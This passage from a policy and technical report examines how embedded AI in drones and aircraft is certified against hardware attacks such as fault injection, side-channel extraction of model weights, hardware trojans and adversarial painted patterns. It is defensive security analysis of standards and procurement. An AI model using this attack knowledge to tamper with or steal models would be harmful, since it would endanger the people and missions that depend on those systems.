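$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.13)^n$$

which gives 75% for ten attempts. If the device locks itself after two, the chance is 24%. A single success rate is therefore not enough, and the laboratory should also report how many attempts the device allows. It should list preparation separately, because an attacker may need thousands of trials to find the right spot on the first device and only a few on the next.

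The evaluation has to measure harm on the drone's actual task, because accuracy per image would not distinguish well between a minor fault and one that makes the mission fail. At 30 milliseconds per image, a truck that stays in view for ten seconds appears in about 330 images. If the drone reports a truck after three detections in a row, a fault that hides the truck in a random half of the images makes almost no difference, because a run of three is still practically certain. But a fault that corrupts the loaded model once can hide every truck until somebody reloads the model.

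For theft, an evaluator should measure the copy's fidelity to the original and compare it with what the thief could achieve without opening the drone. When Coqueret and colleagues made this comparison, their copy reached 88.4% fidelity, and training on the labels alone gave a far worse one. If the labels alone had been enough to reach 85%, protecting the chip against measurement would have achieved little. The evaluator should also report how many adversarial examples carry over from the copy to the original, since the opponent may want the copy for creating them.

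An evaluator can infer little about a fleet from tests on one device. Even if an attack works on all three drones tested, the laboratory can conclude at the 95% confidence level only that it works on at least 37% of the fleet. Testing ten drones would be far more informative, but the evaluator may destroy several of them.

Model updates need a similar comparison, for which the laboratory could run a fixed set of attacks against each new network. A painted pattern that fools one version but not the next is useful to an attacker only briefly, while a start-up glitch works whatever network the drone carries. Tests with altered images can run overnight on an ordinary computer. Fault tests need a laboratory bench, so the owner might repeat them only after a change of chip, compiler or network design. Not repeating them after retraining carries some risk, because retraining may change which weights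 are most sensitive.

The ISO/IEC 25959 proposal covers part of this list. It includes queries and computing time as measures of effort, but does not mention the fidelity of stolen copies or differences between devices.

### Extend the Common Criteria or start again?

Many specialists want to adapt the existing evaluation criteria. ICCC's *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026), an abstract by Mirko Malacario of Italy's cybersecurity agency, argues that certification should evolve rather than be replaced. The practical case for this is strong because Europe already has accredited laboratories, supervisors and rules for withdrawing certificates, and the smartcard industry has shown that a community can write its own attack table without leaving the Common Criteria.

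*Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (ICCC, 2026), presented by Ilyes Azouani of the French testing company CLR Labs, makes this idea more specific by describing a modular protection profile for systems based on machine learning. Evaluators would apply ordinary vulnerability analysis and penetration testing to the AI assets that prEN 18282 defines, for example by trying to replace the weights through the update channel. This should work well against theft and tampering, which need no special knowledge of AI. It is less clear how it would reveal a weakness to an attack such as a painted truck, because the opponent never touches the drone.

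The argument for evaluating AI separately is that judging training data and designing statistical tests require different skills from glitching a processor, and that a scheme built around fixed versions is hard to apply to systems updated monthly. ANSSI's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) calls for dedicated certification schemes for AI systems, which it considers necessary for the use of trusted AI. The ICMC abstract also calls for a framework tailored to AI that covers both the hardware and the algorithm.

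The two positions are closer than they appear. A scheme determines who may test a product and who issues the certificate, while criteria determine how to test it. The EUCC already uses the Common Criteria, and a scheme for AI could do the same. ANSSI evidently sees no contradiction, since it wants dedicated schemes and is basing its own methods on the Common Criteria.

Writing new criteria from scratch for embedded AI would be a mistake. Laboratories already do the glitching, probing and scoring that the AI standards lack, and a second set of criteria would probably separate the hardware from the model again. While the AI Act was still a draft, ENISA noted that standards bodies were writing AI-specific standards partly out of concern that people knew too little about applying existing techniques to AI. Guidance of the kind planned in ISO/IEC 26160 would address that concern with less work.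 A dedicated scheme would still be useful for updates and statistical tests, where the existing rules fit worst.

### A certified chip with an assessed model

Until such a scheme exists, a drone maker may offer a certified chip together with a separate assessment of the neural network. ENISA's *Composite product evaluation for smart cards and similar devices for CC3.1* (2024) covers a precedent from smartcards. One laboratory evaluates the chip, and another can then reuse those results when it evaluates a bank's software on that chip.

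For composite evaluation, the 2026 edition of the Common Criteria has separate requirements for integrating the two parts, testing the functions of the combined product and assessing its vulnerabilities. The chip's maker may, for instance, tell programmers to perform every critical comparison twice, and the second laboratory checks that they did. Such advice is easy to follow for one PIN check, but in a neural network it would apply to millions of multiplications and slow recognition severely.

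For the reconnaissance drone, the two documents would support some claims and leave others open.

| Claim about the drone | Chip certificate | Separate model assessment |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses a network without a valid signature | Supports it, up to the rated attacker | No evidence |
| It recognises trucks in ordinary images | No evidence | Supports it for similar images |
| A painted truck does not fool it | No evidence | Supports it only for the patterns tried |
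| Nobody can measure the weights | Supports it only if the AI accelerator was in scope | No evidence |
| A pulse during recognition does not change the report | Supports it only if the laboratory tested the running network | No evidence |

The combination has one advantage over either document alone. If the signature covers the weights, the certified chip can check that the drone has loaded exactly the network that the other laboratory assessed. But the assessors may have tested a 32-bit version on a workstation, while the drone runs an 8-bit version that a compiler has rearranged. They should repeat their tests on the drone's chip. Even then, a hardware trojan like the one Warnecke and colleagues built could swap the weights after the signature check. Ruling out such a trojan would require evaluating the accelerator's design as well.

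A good evaluation result for the chip also cannot make up for a weak model. Suppose the chip resists attackers with high attack potential, but the network mistakes a tank for an ambulance when someone paints a certain pattern on the tank. The chip will load the genuine weights, protect them from theft and carry out every multiplication correctly, but the system will still identify the tank as an ambulance.

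## Which standards govern AI on civil aircraft and drones?

Civil aviation authorities approve aircraft mainly on evidence about accidental failures. A manufacturer has to show the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, that the most harmful failures are the least likely. On a large airliner, a failure that could destroy the aircraft must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers usually show this by following industry standards that the authorities accept. Separate, newer standards deal with deliberate attacks, mostly those that come through software and networks. An attack on the chip itself can therefore fall outside both groups of standards.

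In vision-based landing, for example, a camera in the aircraft's nose films the runway, a neural network locates the runway's corners in each image, and conventional software calculates how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path. The pilot or autopilot then corrects the course. AIN's *EASA Addresses Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Updated Concept Paper* (2024) mentions visual guidance among the applications in EASA's guidance on AI.

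Small errors matter during landing. Airliners normally descend at about 3 degrees, so if a fault moves the network's aiming point 300 metres towards the aircraft, the aircraft flies about 16 metres too low all the way down. It should cross the start of the runway at a height of only about 15 metres.

### The job of each standard

Most of the standards have two numbers because an American and a European body publish them jointly.

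| Standard | What it covers | Issued |
|---|---|---|
| ARP4754B / ED-79B | Developing aircraft and their systems | 2023 |
| ARP4761A / ED-135 | Assessing what can fail, how badly and how often | 2023 |
| DO-178C / ED-12C | Software | 2011 |
| DO-254 / ED-80 | Electronic hardware | 2000 |
| DO-326A / ED-202A | The process for airworthiness security | 2014 |
| DO-356A / ED-203A | Methods for carrying out that process | 2018 |
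| DO-355A / ED-204A | Security once the aircraft is in service | 2020 |

Under ARP4754B, engineers define the landing function and divide it among cameras, computers and crew. They use ARP4761A to work out what happens when the function fails. If the guidance disappears on a clear day, the pilot can land by sight. If it is wrong in fog but looks right, the aircraft may crash. The worst outcome determines the development assurance level, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety), and higher levels require more evidence.

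DO-178C governs the software. Engineers trace the code to requirements and test it against them. DO-254 plays a similar role for electronic hardware, such as an FPGA that runs the network. Both standards are meant to catch unintentional mistakes.

ARP4761A also covers the calculation of failure rates. Suppose the aircraft has two landing computers, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of failing dangerously in any hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion, well within the limit. An attacker can remove that independence by triggering the same hardware trojan in both computers. Engineers already look for shared causes of failure, and may choose two different processors in case one has a design error. Using different processors also helps against a trojan.

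DO-326A is the standard that deals with attackers. It requires engineers to identify who could interfere with the aircraft's systems, how this could endanger a flight and which protections are necessary. But it covers only "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction", a term that includes malware but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming.

| Event | Where engineers would consider it |
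|---|---|
| Cosmic radiation flips a bit in a stored weight | Safety assessment, as a random fault |
| An intruder loads altered weights through a maintenance port | Security assessment |
| Somebody flips the same bit with an electromagnetic pulse in a repair shop | Probably neither, because the fault is deliberate and the attack physical |
| A supplier hides a trojan in the AI accelerator | Only partly, because hardware checks look mainly for mistakes |
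| A thief measures the weights of a discarded landing computer | Neither, unless the theft could endanger a flight |

Aircraft equipment also has to pass environmental tests, which include exposure to strong radio fields and the effects of lightning. These tests show that a closed box withstands interference from outside, but they are poor evidence that it would withstand an attacker who opens it and holds a coil just above the chip.

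### Why learned behaviour strains the chain

The older standards assume that engineers can trace a requirement to the code that implements it. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explains why this fails for a neural network. No single weight corresponds to a requirement such as "locate the runway at night".

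Testing the code is also less informative for a neural network. A conventional program might have a rule that warns the crew if the aircraft is below 60 metres and no runway is in view. The program can take different paths through this rule, and engineers measure whether their tests have covered them. In a neural network, every image exercises all the neurons to some degree. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can therefore reach 100% coverage. An engineer could achieve this with one picture of a dry runway at noon and still not know how the network performs when the runway is covered in snow.

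This also matters for security, because a reviewer may notice a suspicious line in ordinary code but cannot tell by reading the weights that a value of −123 should be 5.

Bezzecchi and colleagues also warn that moving a trained network to the smaller computer on board can subtly change its answers.

### The unfinished standard for machine learning

The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 is supposed to close these gaps. SAE International, an American engineering society, and EUROCAE, its European partner for this work, set up a joint committee in 2019. The committee described its seventh draft to the FAA in their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The first edition covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic control. It applies only to networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to assurance level C.

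A system for landing in fog, where a wrong answer could be catastrophic, would therefore be outside its scope. The manufacturer could start with a clear-weather system that only advises the pilot. This would also limit the harm from an attack on the chip, if the pilot keeps checking the runway.

The draft introduces the "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models and the data processing needed to run them. For the landing system, the constituent would include the program that resizes the camera image. Engineers treat the constituent as one unit when they gather evidence.

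A neural network for an aircraft is developed in a W-shaped process made of two connected Vs. In the first V, engineers specify what the network has to do and in which conditions, for instance how accurately it must locate a runway in rain. They collect and label images, divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing, train the network and check it against the requirements. In the second V, they convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer. DO-178C still governs the resulting software, and DO-254 the hardware. But engineers cannot confirm that the converted network behaves like the trained one by testing the software or the hardware alone, so they have to test them together. The evidence from this whole process is called learning assurance.

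The draft leaves out information security. According to the committee's presentation, the sensors, graphics processors, memory and data links that support the network "are treated as random hardware". This presumably means that engineers estimate how often these parts fail, as they do for other equipment. That is reasonable for accidental faults. If memory errors corrupted the landing network once in 100,000 hours, a fleet flying a million hours a year could expect ten cases a year, and engineers could add error correction until the number was low enough. There is no comparable rate for deliberate attacks, such as a person using a pulse generator to cause errors.

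The presentation also describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. A hardware attack doesn't fit this division well, because it can disturb the chip and make a correct, qualified model give wrong answers.

In July 2025, the committee approved a subgroup on information security to compare existing guidance with what AI needs. EUROCAE's *WG-114* working group page listed a separate report on information security concerns as a draft in late October 2026. ED-324 was also still a draft. The committee had received about 1,800 comments on it in the first American ballot and had aimed to publish it in June 2026, but the page gave 31 December as the target for both documents. The security report is an assessment of concerns, so even if it appears on time, manufacturers may have to wait longer for requirements they can test against.

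### The American approach

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. One of the first was Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level, a small neural network that suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot. Collins chose a level D function, which has little potential for harm, and described the network's design, training data and test results to the FAA. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins and the FAA then agreed on what evidence would show that the network met the existing rules.

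The FAA is concerned that ED-324 concentrates on how engineers develop a network and gives too little weight to how the finished network performs. It wants measurements of the deployed system, including its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. This is closer to how a security laboratory works, but measuring sensitivity to altered images would not show how the network responds to a glitched processor.

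*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), the final report of an FAA-sponsored project that ran from 2021 to 2024, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. It finds that safety assurance must advance significantly before AI can take on critical functions. It also assesses run-time assurance, in which a simpler system monitors the AI during flight and a backup takes over if something goes wrong.

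Run-time assurance is the most useful of these ideas against hardware attacks, because a monitor can react to a wrong output whatever caused it. A monitor for the landing system could compare the network's approach path with one calculated from satellite navigation, and warn the crew to abort the landing if the two differ by more than 10 metres in height. This would catch the 300-metre error described earlier, but an attacker could still move the aiming point by up to about 190 metres without triggering the warning. The monitor also has to run on a separate chip with its own power supply, since one voltage glitch could otherwise disable both the network and the monitor.

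### EASA's proposal and what comes after it

EASA started with general rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. Its proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains detailed specifications and guidance on how to meet them. EASA wrote it in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and accepted comments from 10 November 2025 to 10 March 2026. The proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them under their supervision. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a site for drone pilots, says the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service.

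EASA built its proposal on the second issue of its AI concept paper, from March 2024. Under that paper's security objectives, a manufacturer identifies the security risks that affect safety, including those specific to machine learning. It then documents how it will reduce them and verifies that the measures work. EASA adjusts these objectives to the level of risk, separately from the safety objectives.

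These sensible steps would allow a manufacturer to include fault injection, but they do not guarantee that it will. If the manufacturer assumes that nobody can reach the landing computer, it has no reason to send the computer to a laboratory for laser testing. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) makes the related criticism that EASA's framework sets objectives without specifying the tools and processes for achieving them.

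A second proposal is meant to connect these general specifications to the rules for particular parts of aviation, such as aircraft design and air traffic control. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* said it was planned for 2026. In September, however, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments on the first proposal or released the second.

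In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and advanced automation, including operations with no person present. Such operations lose the safeguard of a pilot who can look at the runway and reject a bad approach path, whichever chip produced it. This safeguard is imperfect, because people can trust a system too much. In a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) warned that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

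### Who guards the workshop?

The aircraft standards largely leave out physical attacks, so much depends on the organisations that handle the equipment. EASA's information security rules (Part-IS) cover these organisations through two regulations. According to EASA, the first took effect on 16 October 2025 and applies mainly to companies that design and build aircraft. The second took effect on 22 February 2026 and applies to airlines, maintenance companies and air traffic services, among others.

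Each organisation has to run an information security management system. EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-IS.AR Issue 1, Amendment 1* (2025) describes this as a systematic way to protect information so that the organisation can meet its operational and safety objectives. The organisation looks for security risks that could endanger flights, reduces them, watches for incidents and reports serious ones to the authority.

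For a company that repairs landing computers, this could mean locking the workshop, recording who opened each computer and checking the software before returning it. These measures make it harder for a technician to tamper with a chip unnoticed. But they don't make the chip more resistant to attack, and they stop helping once a computer leaves the company's control. Airlines sell used parts and scrap old aircraft, so an attacker may be able to buy a landing computer legally and take it apart.

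The main weakness of leaving physical attacks out of the security assessment is that they can enable electronic ones. An attacker who glitches the start-up of a scrapped landing computer and extracts a key that the whole fleet shares might use it to sign altered weights for other aircraft. That second step is an electronic attack, which DO-326A covers. A careful assessment should therefore assume that somebody already has a complete landing computer and every secret stored in it.

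### Drones and operational risk

Europe regulates civil drones according to how dangerous the flight is. The "open" category covers drones under 25 kilograms that stay within the pilot's sight and no higher than 120 metres. Operators do not need permission for each flight. Manufacturers must meet product rules, such as those on weight, speed and remote identification, but the drones do not go through the certification process that airliners do.

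Riskier flights, such as those beyond the pilot's sight, fall into the "specific" category. The operator usually carries out a risk assessment called SORA, which considers the drone's size and speed, the people below and other aircraft nearby. It gives the flight a level from I to VI. At higher levels, EASA must verify the drone's design, and at the highest ones the drone needs a type certificate. Flights as dangerous as those of crewed aircraft, such as those carrying passengers, belong to the "certified" category. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* includes a 2024 proposal on the airworthiness of drones that need certification and the upkeep of those in the specific category.

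The military reconnaissance drone is outside this system, but a road authority could use a similar one to count lorries. A three-kilogram version flying within sight would normally be in the open category, so its maker could sell it without following DO-326A or ED-324. A longer flight along a motorway would move it to the specific category, and somebody would have to assess the risk of the drone falling on a car. That assessment would hardly concern the vehicle-recognition network, because miscounting lorries would not injure anyone.

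This would change if the network also chose emergency landing sites. It would then become part of the safety case, because mistaking a busy road for an empty one could kill people. SORA is still a weak tool for finding attacks on the network's chip. The version EASA first adopted excluded security except where it affects the drone's airworthiness, such as protection against electromagnetic interference.

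New rules will subject small drones to some of the security requirements they now escape. EASA lists drone manufacturers among those affected by its AI rules, and Part-IS among the related regulations. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act exempts products certified under aviation law, but it covers drones without such a certificate. Its main obligations begin in December 2027. Makers of uncertified drones will then have to limit opportunities for attack and protect stored data, for example by encrypting it. This should discourage unencrypted storage and open debug ports, although the Act does not require laser fault-injection tests on the chip.

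### What an approval is worth against a physical attack

An approval of the landing system would be good evidence that the neural network works in the conditions its engineers tested, and that random hardware failures are rare enough. It would also show that the manufacturer had considered attacks through computer networks and maintenance ports. Some of the measures behind the approval, such as error correction, different processors and independent monitors, would make certain physical attacks harder. But the approval alone would not show that anyone had tested the system against those attacks. It would be even weaker evidence of protection against model theft, because the approval concerns flight safety and theft does not directly endanger the aircraft.

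For an airliner, this division of labour is defensible. The aircraft is kept at guarded airports, and anyone who could reach its computers unobserved could also sabotage it by simpler means, such as cutting a cable. This reasoning is much weaker for a delivery drone that lands in gardens, where anybody can pick it up, open it and perhaps put it back into service. A buyer worried about this should ask for a separate laboratory evaluation, such as one under the Common Criteria, and check that its scope includes the AI accelerator while it runs the neural network.

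## Which rules and tests apply to military systems?

Armed forces mostly approve their own equipment, so the civil aviation standards do not bind the army that buys the 300 reconnaissance drones. The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), the two EU laws that set security requirements for AI and connected products, also exclude defence, but in different ways. The difference matters for a drone built from commercial parts.

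### What EU law leaves out

*Article 2* of the EU AI Act exempts AI that a ministry or company sells, puts into service or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", so the exemption depends on what people do with a system. *Recital 24* gives two main reasons: national security is the responsibility of the member states, and international law is a more suitable framework for regulating lethal force.

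A military system can lose its exemption from the Act when its use changes. If the army flies its drones over a flooded town to look for survivors, even for a week, the Act applies to that use and the army has to make sure the system complies. This may not require much work, because the Act's strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems.

The CRA excludes products developed or modified exclusively for defence or national security, and products designed specifically to process classified information. The European Commission's *FAQs on the CRA* explain that dual-use products, which have both civil and military applications, remain subject to the law unless they are modified exclusively for defence.

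| Case | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Drone designed for the army alone, on military missions | Exempt | Exempt |
| Civil drone that the army buys unchanged | Military use exempt | Applies to the manufacturer |
| One model sold to armies and road authorities | Applies to the provider; military use exempt | Applies to the manufacturer |
| Army drone on a civilian rescue mission | Applies to that use | Probably still exempt |
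| Commercial computer module inside an army drone | Does not regulate the bare module | Applies to the module's manufacturer |

The last case helps military buyers most. From December 2027, a company that sells computer modules on the EU market must meet the CRA's security requirements even if some of its customers build exempt drones. Most of these requirements do not apply to modules already on the market unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them, but manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities in older products too. An army workshop that assembles drones for its own use does not place them on the market, so the CRA does not apply to the workshop.

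The European Union only encourages member states to ensure the same or a higher level of protection for exempt products. Member states can set extra security requirements when they buy products that the CRA covers, as long as the requirements are necessary and proportionate.

*The AI Act National Security Exception*, an article on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, and that existing case law may narrow the exemption. For example, a drone that soldiers fly along a border to look for smugglers could plausibly fall under either national or public security.

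### What fills the gap

A military buyer that wants more than product law requires has to put it in the contract. For instance, the army could make the drone's resistance to glitching a condition of delivery. If the contract does not mention physical attacks, the manufacturer has little reason to pay for tests against them.

Military airworthiness authorities decide whether an aircraft is safe to fly. European countries have developed common military requirements modelled on EASA's, which each country adopts for itself. In the United States, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances* lists a December 2024 airworthiness policy as in force. (The Department of Defense has used the name Department of War since September 2025.) As in civil aviation, airworthiness checks may barely cover the network that recognises vehicles.

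Security accreditation, which is unrelated to the accreditation of laboratories, covers networks, staff and buildings as well as equipment. An official reviews a system's remaining risks and decides whether it may operate or handle classified information. The official may accept an untested chip as one of those risks.

NATO's TEMPEST rules limit stray emissions from equipment that handles classified information, so that an eavesdropper outside the building cannot reconstruct that information. NATO does not publish the limits. A drone's computer could meet them and still reveal its AI model's weights to someone holding a probe a millimetre above the chip.

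### The European Defence Agency's guidance

The European Defence Agency (EDA) helps EU countries develop military equipment together. EU defence ministries approved the EDA's *White Paper Trustworthiness For AI in Defence* (2025) in December 2024. The white paper is guidance, so no manufacturer has to follow it. Two of its annexes cover risk analysis and the development process.

The European Defence Agency's *Risk Assessment Guideline for AI-Based Systems Annex* (2025) has 19 headings, ranging from unsuitable test data to soldiers losing their skills because they rely on AI. It lists the possible damage, suitable metrics and countermeasures for nearly all of them. The deliberate attacks it covers are altered inputs, poisoned training data and what it calls oracle attacks, in which an attacker replaces the model or learns about it from its answers.

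Hardware has one heading, which covers failures that repeat, delay or corrupt data. The suggested metrics are maintainability and availability, and the countermeasures are redundant hardware and extra software checks. Side-channel attacks, fault injection and hardware trojans do not appear.

Under that heading, the annex warns that a hardware failure can repeat data and so make the system repeat its output. Gaine and colleagues caused this deliberately, using an electromagnetic pulse to make a network repeat its previous answer. A second chip would help if the first one broke, but it would not stop a thief from recovering the weights by measurement, and it might contain the same trojan.

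The annex does advise developers to specify an adversarial threat model and to protect the physical environment of the data and the algorithm. Either recommendation could cover hardware attacks, but nothing in the annex would alert a team that did not already know about them.

The European Defence Agency's *Reference Frameworks and Toolkits Examples Annex* (2025) divides development into ten levels, each ending in a review.

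| Level | Stage | Main concern of the review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First principles | Sound mathematics and military usefulness |
| 1 | Goal-oriented research | Scientific quality of the first experiments |
| 2 | Proof of principle | Reproducible evidence for the research claims |
| 3 | Systems development | Software practice, interfaces and documentation |
| 4 | Proof of concept | Benefits on real data; security where necessary |
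| 5 | AI capability | Completion of the planned checks; untested scenarios |
| 6 | Application | Code quality and product requirements |
| 7 | Integration | Data pipelines and test suites |
| 8 | System ready | All specifications, and whether to deploy |
| 9 | Monitoring | Performance in service and the next release |

The head of the research laboratory leads the first review, which the armed forces may join. Military technical reviewers take part at level 1, and specialists in applied AI and engineering do the review at level 3.

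The EDA wants developers to consider security from level 1, which is early enough to influence the choice of chip. But the annex discusses processors mainly in terms of speed and computational load, and none of its reviews requires testers to attack the hardware. It also advises against choosing the deployment environment before level 6. That makes sense when the choice is between a cloud service and a local computer. But if the drone's designers also waited until level 6 to choose the processor, they would be choosing it after the security review at level 4.

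After deployment, any change to a component or module sends the system back to level 7 or earlier. An army that replaced its neural network every month would repeat the integration tests about two dozen times in two years. Much of this testing could run automatically, for example with a fixed reference dataset. Developers can also use metamorphic testing, which checks whether the outputs for related inputs compare as they should. If they slightly darken a picture of a truck, the network should still classify it as a truck. Running these tests on the drone's own chip would also reveal some corrupted weights.

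### Programme protection in the United States

American policy deals with hardware attacks much more directly. The Department of Defense's *Technology and Program Protection to Maintain Technological Advantage* (2020), an instruction the department still listed as in force in late August 2026, requires programmes to manage the risk of exploitation from early research until disposal. It warns that somebody may compromise chips in the supply chain, including those in spare parts, to cause failures later. It also covers attacks through maintenance and test equipment, and reverse engineering of systems lost on the battlefield.

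Research managers and lead systems engineers are responsible for assessing these risks, using threat assessments from defence intelligence organisations. The measures go into a programme protection plan. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering approves the plan for the largest programmes under the department's direct control. For most others, the armed service's acquisition executive or a deputy approves it. Approval therefore comes from senior officials in the same organisation. Outside laboratories are not automatically involved, although the department runs a centre with expertise in testing hardware and software.

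Anti-tamper measures are meant to prevent or delay the reverse engineering of "critical program information". The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting “Critical Program Information” Within DoD* reproduces a 2008 definition, which includes elements whose loss would let an adversary "defeat, counter, copy, or reverse engineer" a capability. The drone's network could qualify, because an opponent who knows which trucks it misses can hide trucks from it. This classification matters because the anti-tamper requirements apply to information the programme has identified as critical. According to slides from the Department of Defense (2023), the anti-tamper directive gives the Secretary of the Air Force a leading role across the department.

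Other instructions deal specifically with chips. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5200.44* (2024) addresses supply-chain risks to mission-critical functions, and its *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) covers access to chips it can trust. A Department of Defense (2023) presentation summarises the approach as using trusted suppliers when available and other assurance methods when not.

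According to Rambus, a company that sells chip security technology, programmes must use accredited suppliers and processes for chips designed for one particular use, or request a waiver. A drone maker that buys an ordinary commercial module usually cannot choose an accredited supply chain, so it has to rely on other methods, such as inspecting samples and checking firmware.

A programme starts its protection plan early in the acquisition process. Under the Department of Defense's *PPP Outline and Guidance* (2011), it prepared the first version for Milestone A, the decision to start maturing the technology. Engineers could leave gaps if they documented how they would fill them. At that point, the drone's plan might record that opponents will capture about six drones a month and that nobody has chosen the processor yet. A later version would specify secure boot and key storage before anyone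 ordered parts.

AFACPO's *MPM Update*, a notice about an American acquisition process model, describes a cycle in which teams assess threats, identify critical functions, estimate the risk to the mission and then test. The department also adapts protection planning to the type of purchase, including a separate route for urgent needs. This avoids unnecessary work on a simple drone, but it also lets teams in a hurry decide that their programme needs very little protection.

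### Secure by Design in the United Kingdom

In 2023, the British Ministry of Defence began replacing traditional security accreditation with Secure by Design. Previously, an accreditor reviewed a system and decided whether its risks were acceptable. Now the delivery team must manage the system's cyber risk from the first requirements until disposal, and an official called the senior responsible owner is accountable for the remaining risk.

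This should help with hardware, because the team has to think about security while it can still choose a different chip. Its weakness is that the official who decides which tests are necessary usually answers for cost and schedule too. If a glitching test would delay the drones by two months, an official who required it would have to explain the delay.

The ministry added AI-specific duties in November 2024 with JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI. The directive covers the whole life of an AI system, including its safety and security, and makes senior officers in each part of the ministry responsible for how their organisation uses AI. A team could probably use tests on images to provide much of the evidence that a network is reliable, but it would still need to consider in the Secure by Design risk assessment whether somebody could disturb the chip.

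| | EDA guidance | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses hardware threats | Nobody has to; each country decides | Research managers and lead systems engineers | The delivery team |
| When | Security from level 1, but no specific hardware step | From early research until disposal | From the first requirements until disposal |
| Who checks | Reviewers at the end of each level | Senior officials in the department or armed service | The senior responsible owner, with internal specialists |
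| What is public | The guidance | The main policies, but generally not the plans or results | The main policies, but generally not the assessments or results |

The American rules are the clearest about captured equipment and compromised chips. The British rules make it easiest to tell who is to blame if nobody considered the threat. Neither automatically requires an independent laboratory to test every drone, so the quality of the assessment depends heavily on the team's expertise.

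### Buying drones quickly

In July 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to treat small drones as consumables, like ammunition, and gave commanders more freedom to buy them. The Drone Dominance programme, announced that December, planned a first phase of 30,000 drones at about $5,000 each. Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review set a three-month target for contracts to exploit new commercial technology. A July 2026 memo from the Department of War (2026) cites a broader order to eliminate or revise unnecessary supplementary procurement regulations. India, by contrast, has added mandatory inspection of Army drones at its AASHVAST laboratories.

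The argument for fielding drones quickly is that soldiers need them now and opponents adapt. If an enemy learns to jam a drone's radio within three months, a drone that spends those months in a laboratory may be obsolete on delivery. A unit without drones may have to send people to watch the road instead. For a one-way drone, the risk of someone extracting its model afterwards may seem acceptable.

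Security engineers can answer that buying in bulk repeats any mistake in every unit. If all 30,000 drones share a signing key or a flawed start-up program, an opponent who finds the weakness in one drone could use it against all of them.

The size of the order affects the two main costs, laboratory evaluation and protective hardware, differently. If an evaluation costs $300,000 and each drone costs $5,000, the evaluation adds $1,000 per drone to an order of 300, but only $10, or 0.2% of the price, to an order of 30,000. Protective hardware does not become cheaper in the same way. At $3,372 per unit, the figure in one of GAO's 2004 cases, it would add two-thirds to the price of each drone. A large order of cheap drones is therefore a good reason to test the design thoroughly, even if expensive protection for each drone makes no sense.

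Time is harder to save. ENISA estimates that testing a new chip takes three person-months, so two evaluators would need about six weeks, half of Britain's three-month target. Armed forces could avoid much of this delay by evaluating a few computer modules in advance and letting drone makers choose among them. The module usually changes less often than the airframe or the neural network, so one evaluation could cover several drones.

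If nobody has evaluated a module, the army could spend a few days checking the debug port, storage encryption and software signatures, then deploy a small first batch of drones while the laboratory continues its evaluation. The laboratory might still find a serious flaw in the boot ROM after those drones enter service, so the army should keep its most sensitive AI models off them until the evaluation is complete.

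### Reusing a civil certificate

If the drone's module has an EUCC certificate, the army can reuse much of the work behind it, including the functional tests, the design review and, where the evaluation covered them, the factory inspections. The army should still check that the certificate covers the functions the drone relies on.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act may make more certified parts available. *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that the Act sorts products into three tiers with increasingly demanding obligations. The highest tier includes secure elements, the small protected chips that store keys, and the Commission can require European certificates for products in that tier. Many products in the lowest tier will need only the manufacturer's own assessment, which is much weaker evidence for a military buyer.

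Above all, the army cannot adopt the assumption about the attacker unchanged. In the earlier example, glitching the start-up scored 22 points on the security-box table, nine of them for obtaining samples. An opponent who picks up six drones a month gets samples easily, and without those nine points the score is too low for any rating. The official rules do not provide for this recalculation, but a military buyer can make it when deciding how much to trust the certificate.

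A state's spies may also have stolen design documents that the evaluators treated as secret. Its engineers can work on the chip for a year and repeat a destructive experiment on the next captured drone.

Civil certification relies partly on researchers publishing new attacks so that certificate holders can respond. An intelligence service, however, has good reason to keep its attacks secret. The United States has a Foreign Materiel Program for obtaining and studying other countries' equipment, and the department's list shows that the instruction for running it is classified. The army should expect its opponents to obtain and study its drones in the same way.

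The army's specialists could start from the civil laboratory's report, if the manufacturer agrees to share it, and add attacks that are too sensitive to disclose to a civil laboratory. They should test delivered drones as well as samples chosen by the manufacturer, because a hostile state may have tampered with the supply chain after certification.

### What outsiders cannot judge

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some results secret. If a report revealed how far the voltage must drop before a drone's sensor reacts, an opponent would know to keep the voltage just above that level. Some policies are secret too. The Department of War's list includes a classified instruction on encrypting imagery from aircraft and the control links of uncrewed aircraft. Outsiders can read its title but cannot check whether its requirements are adequate.

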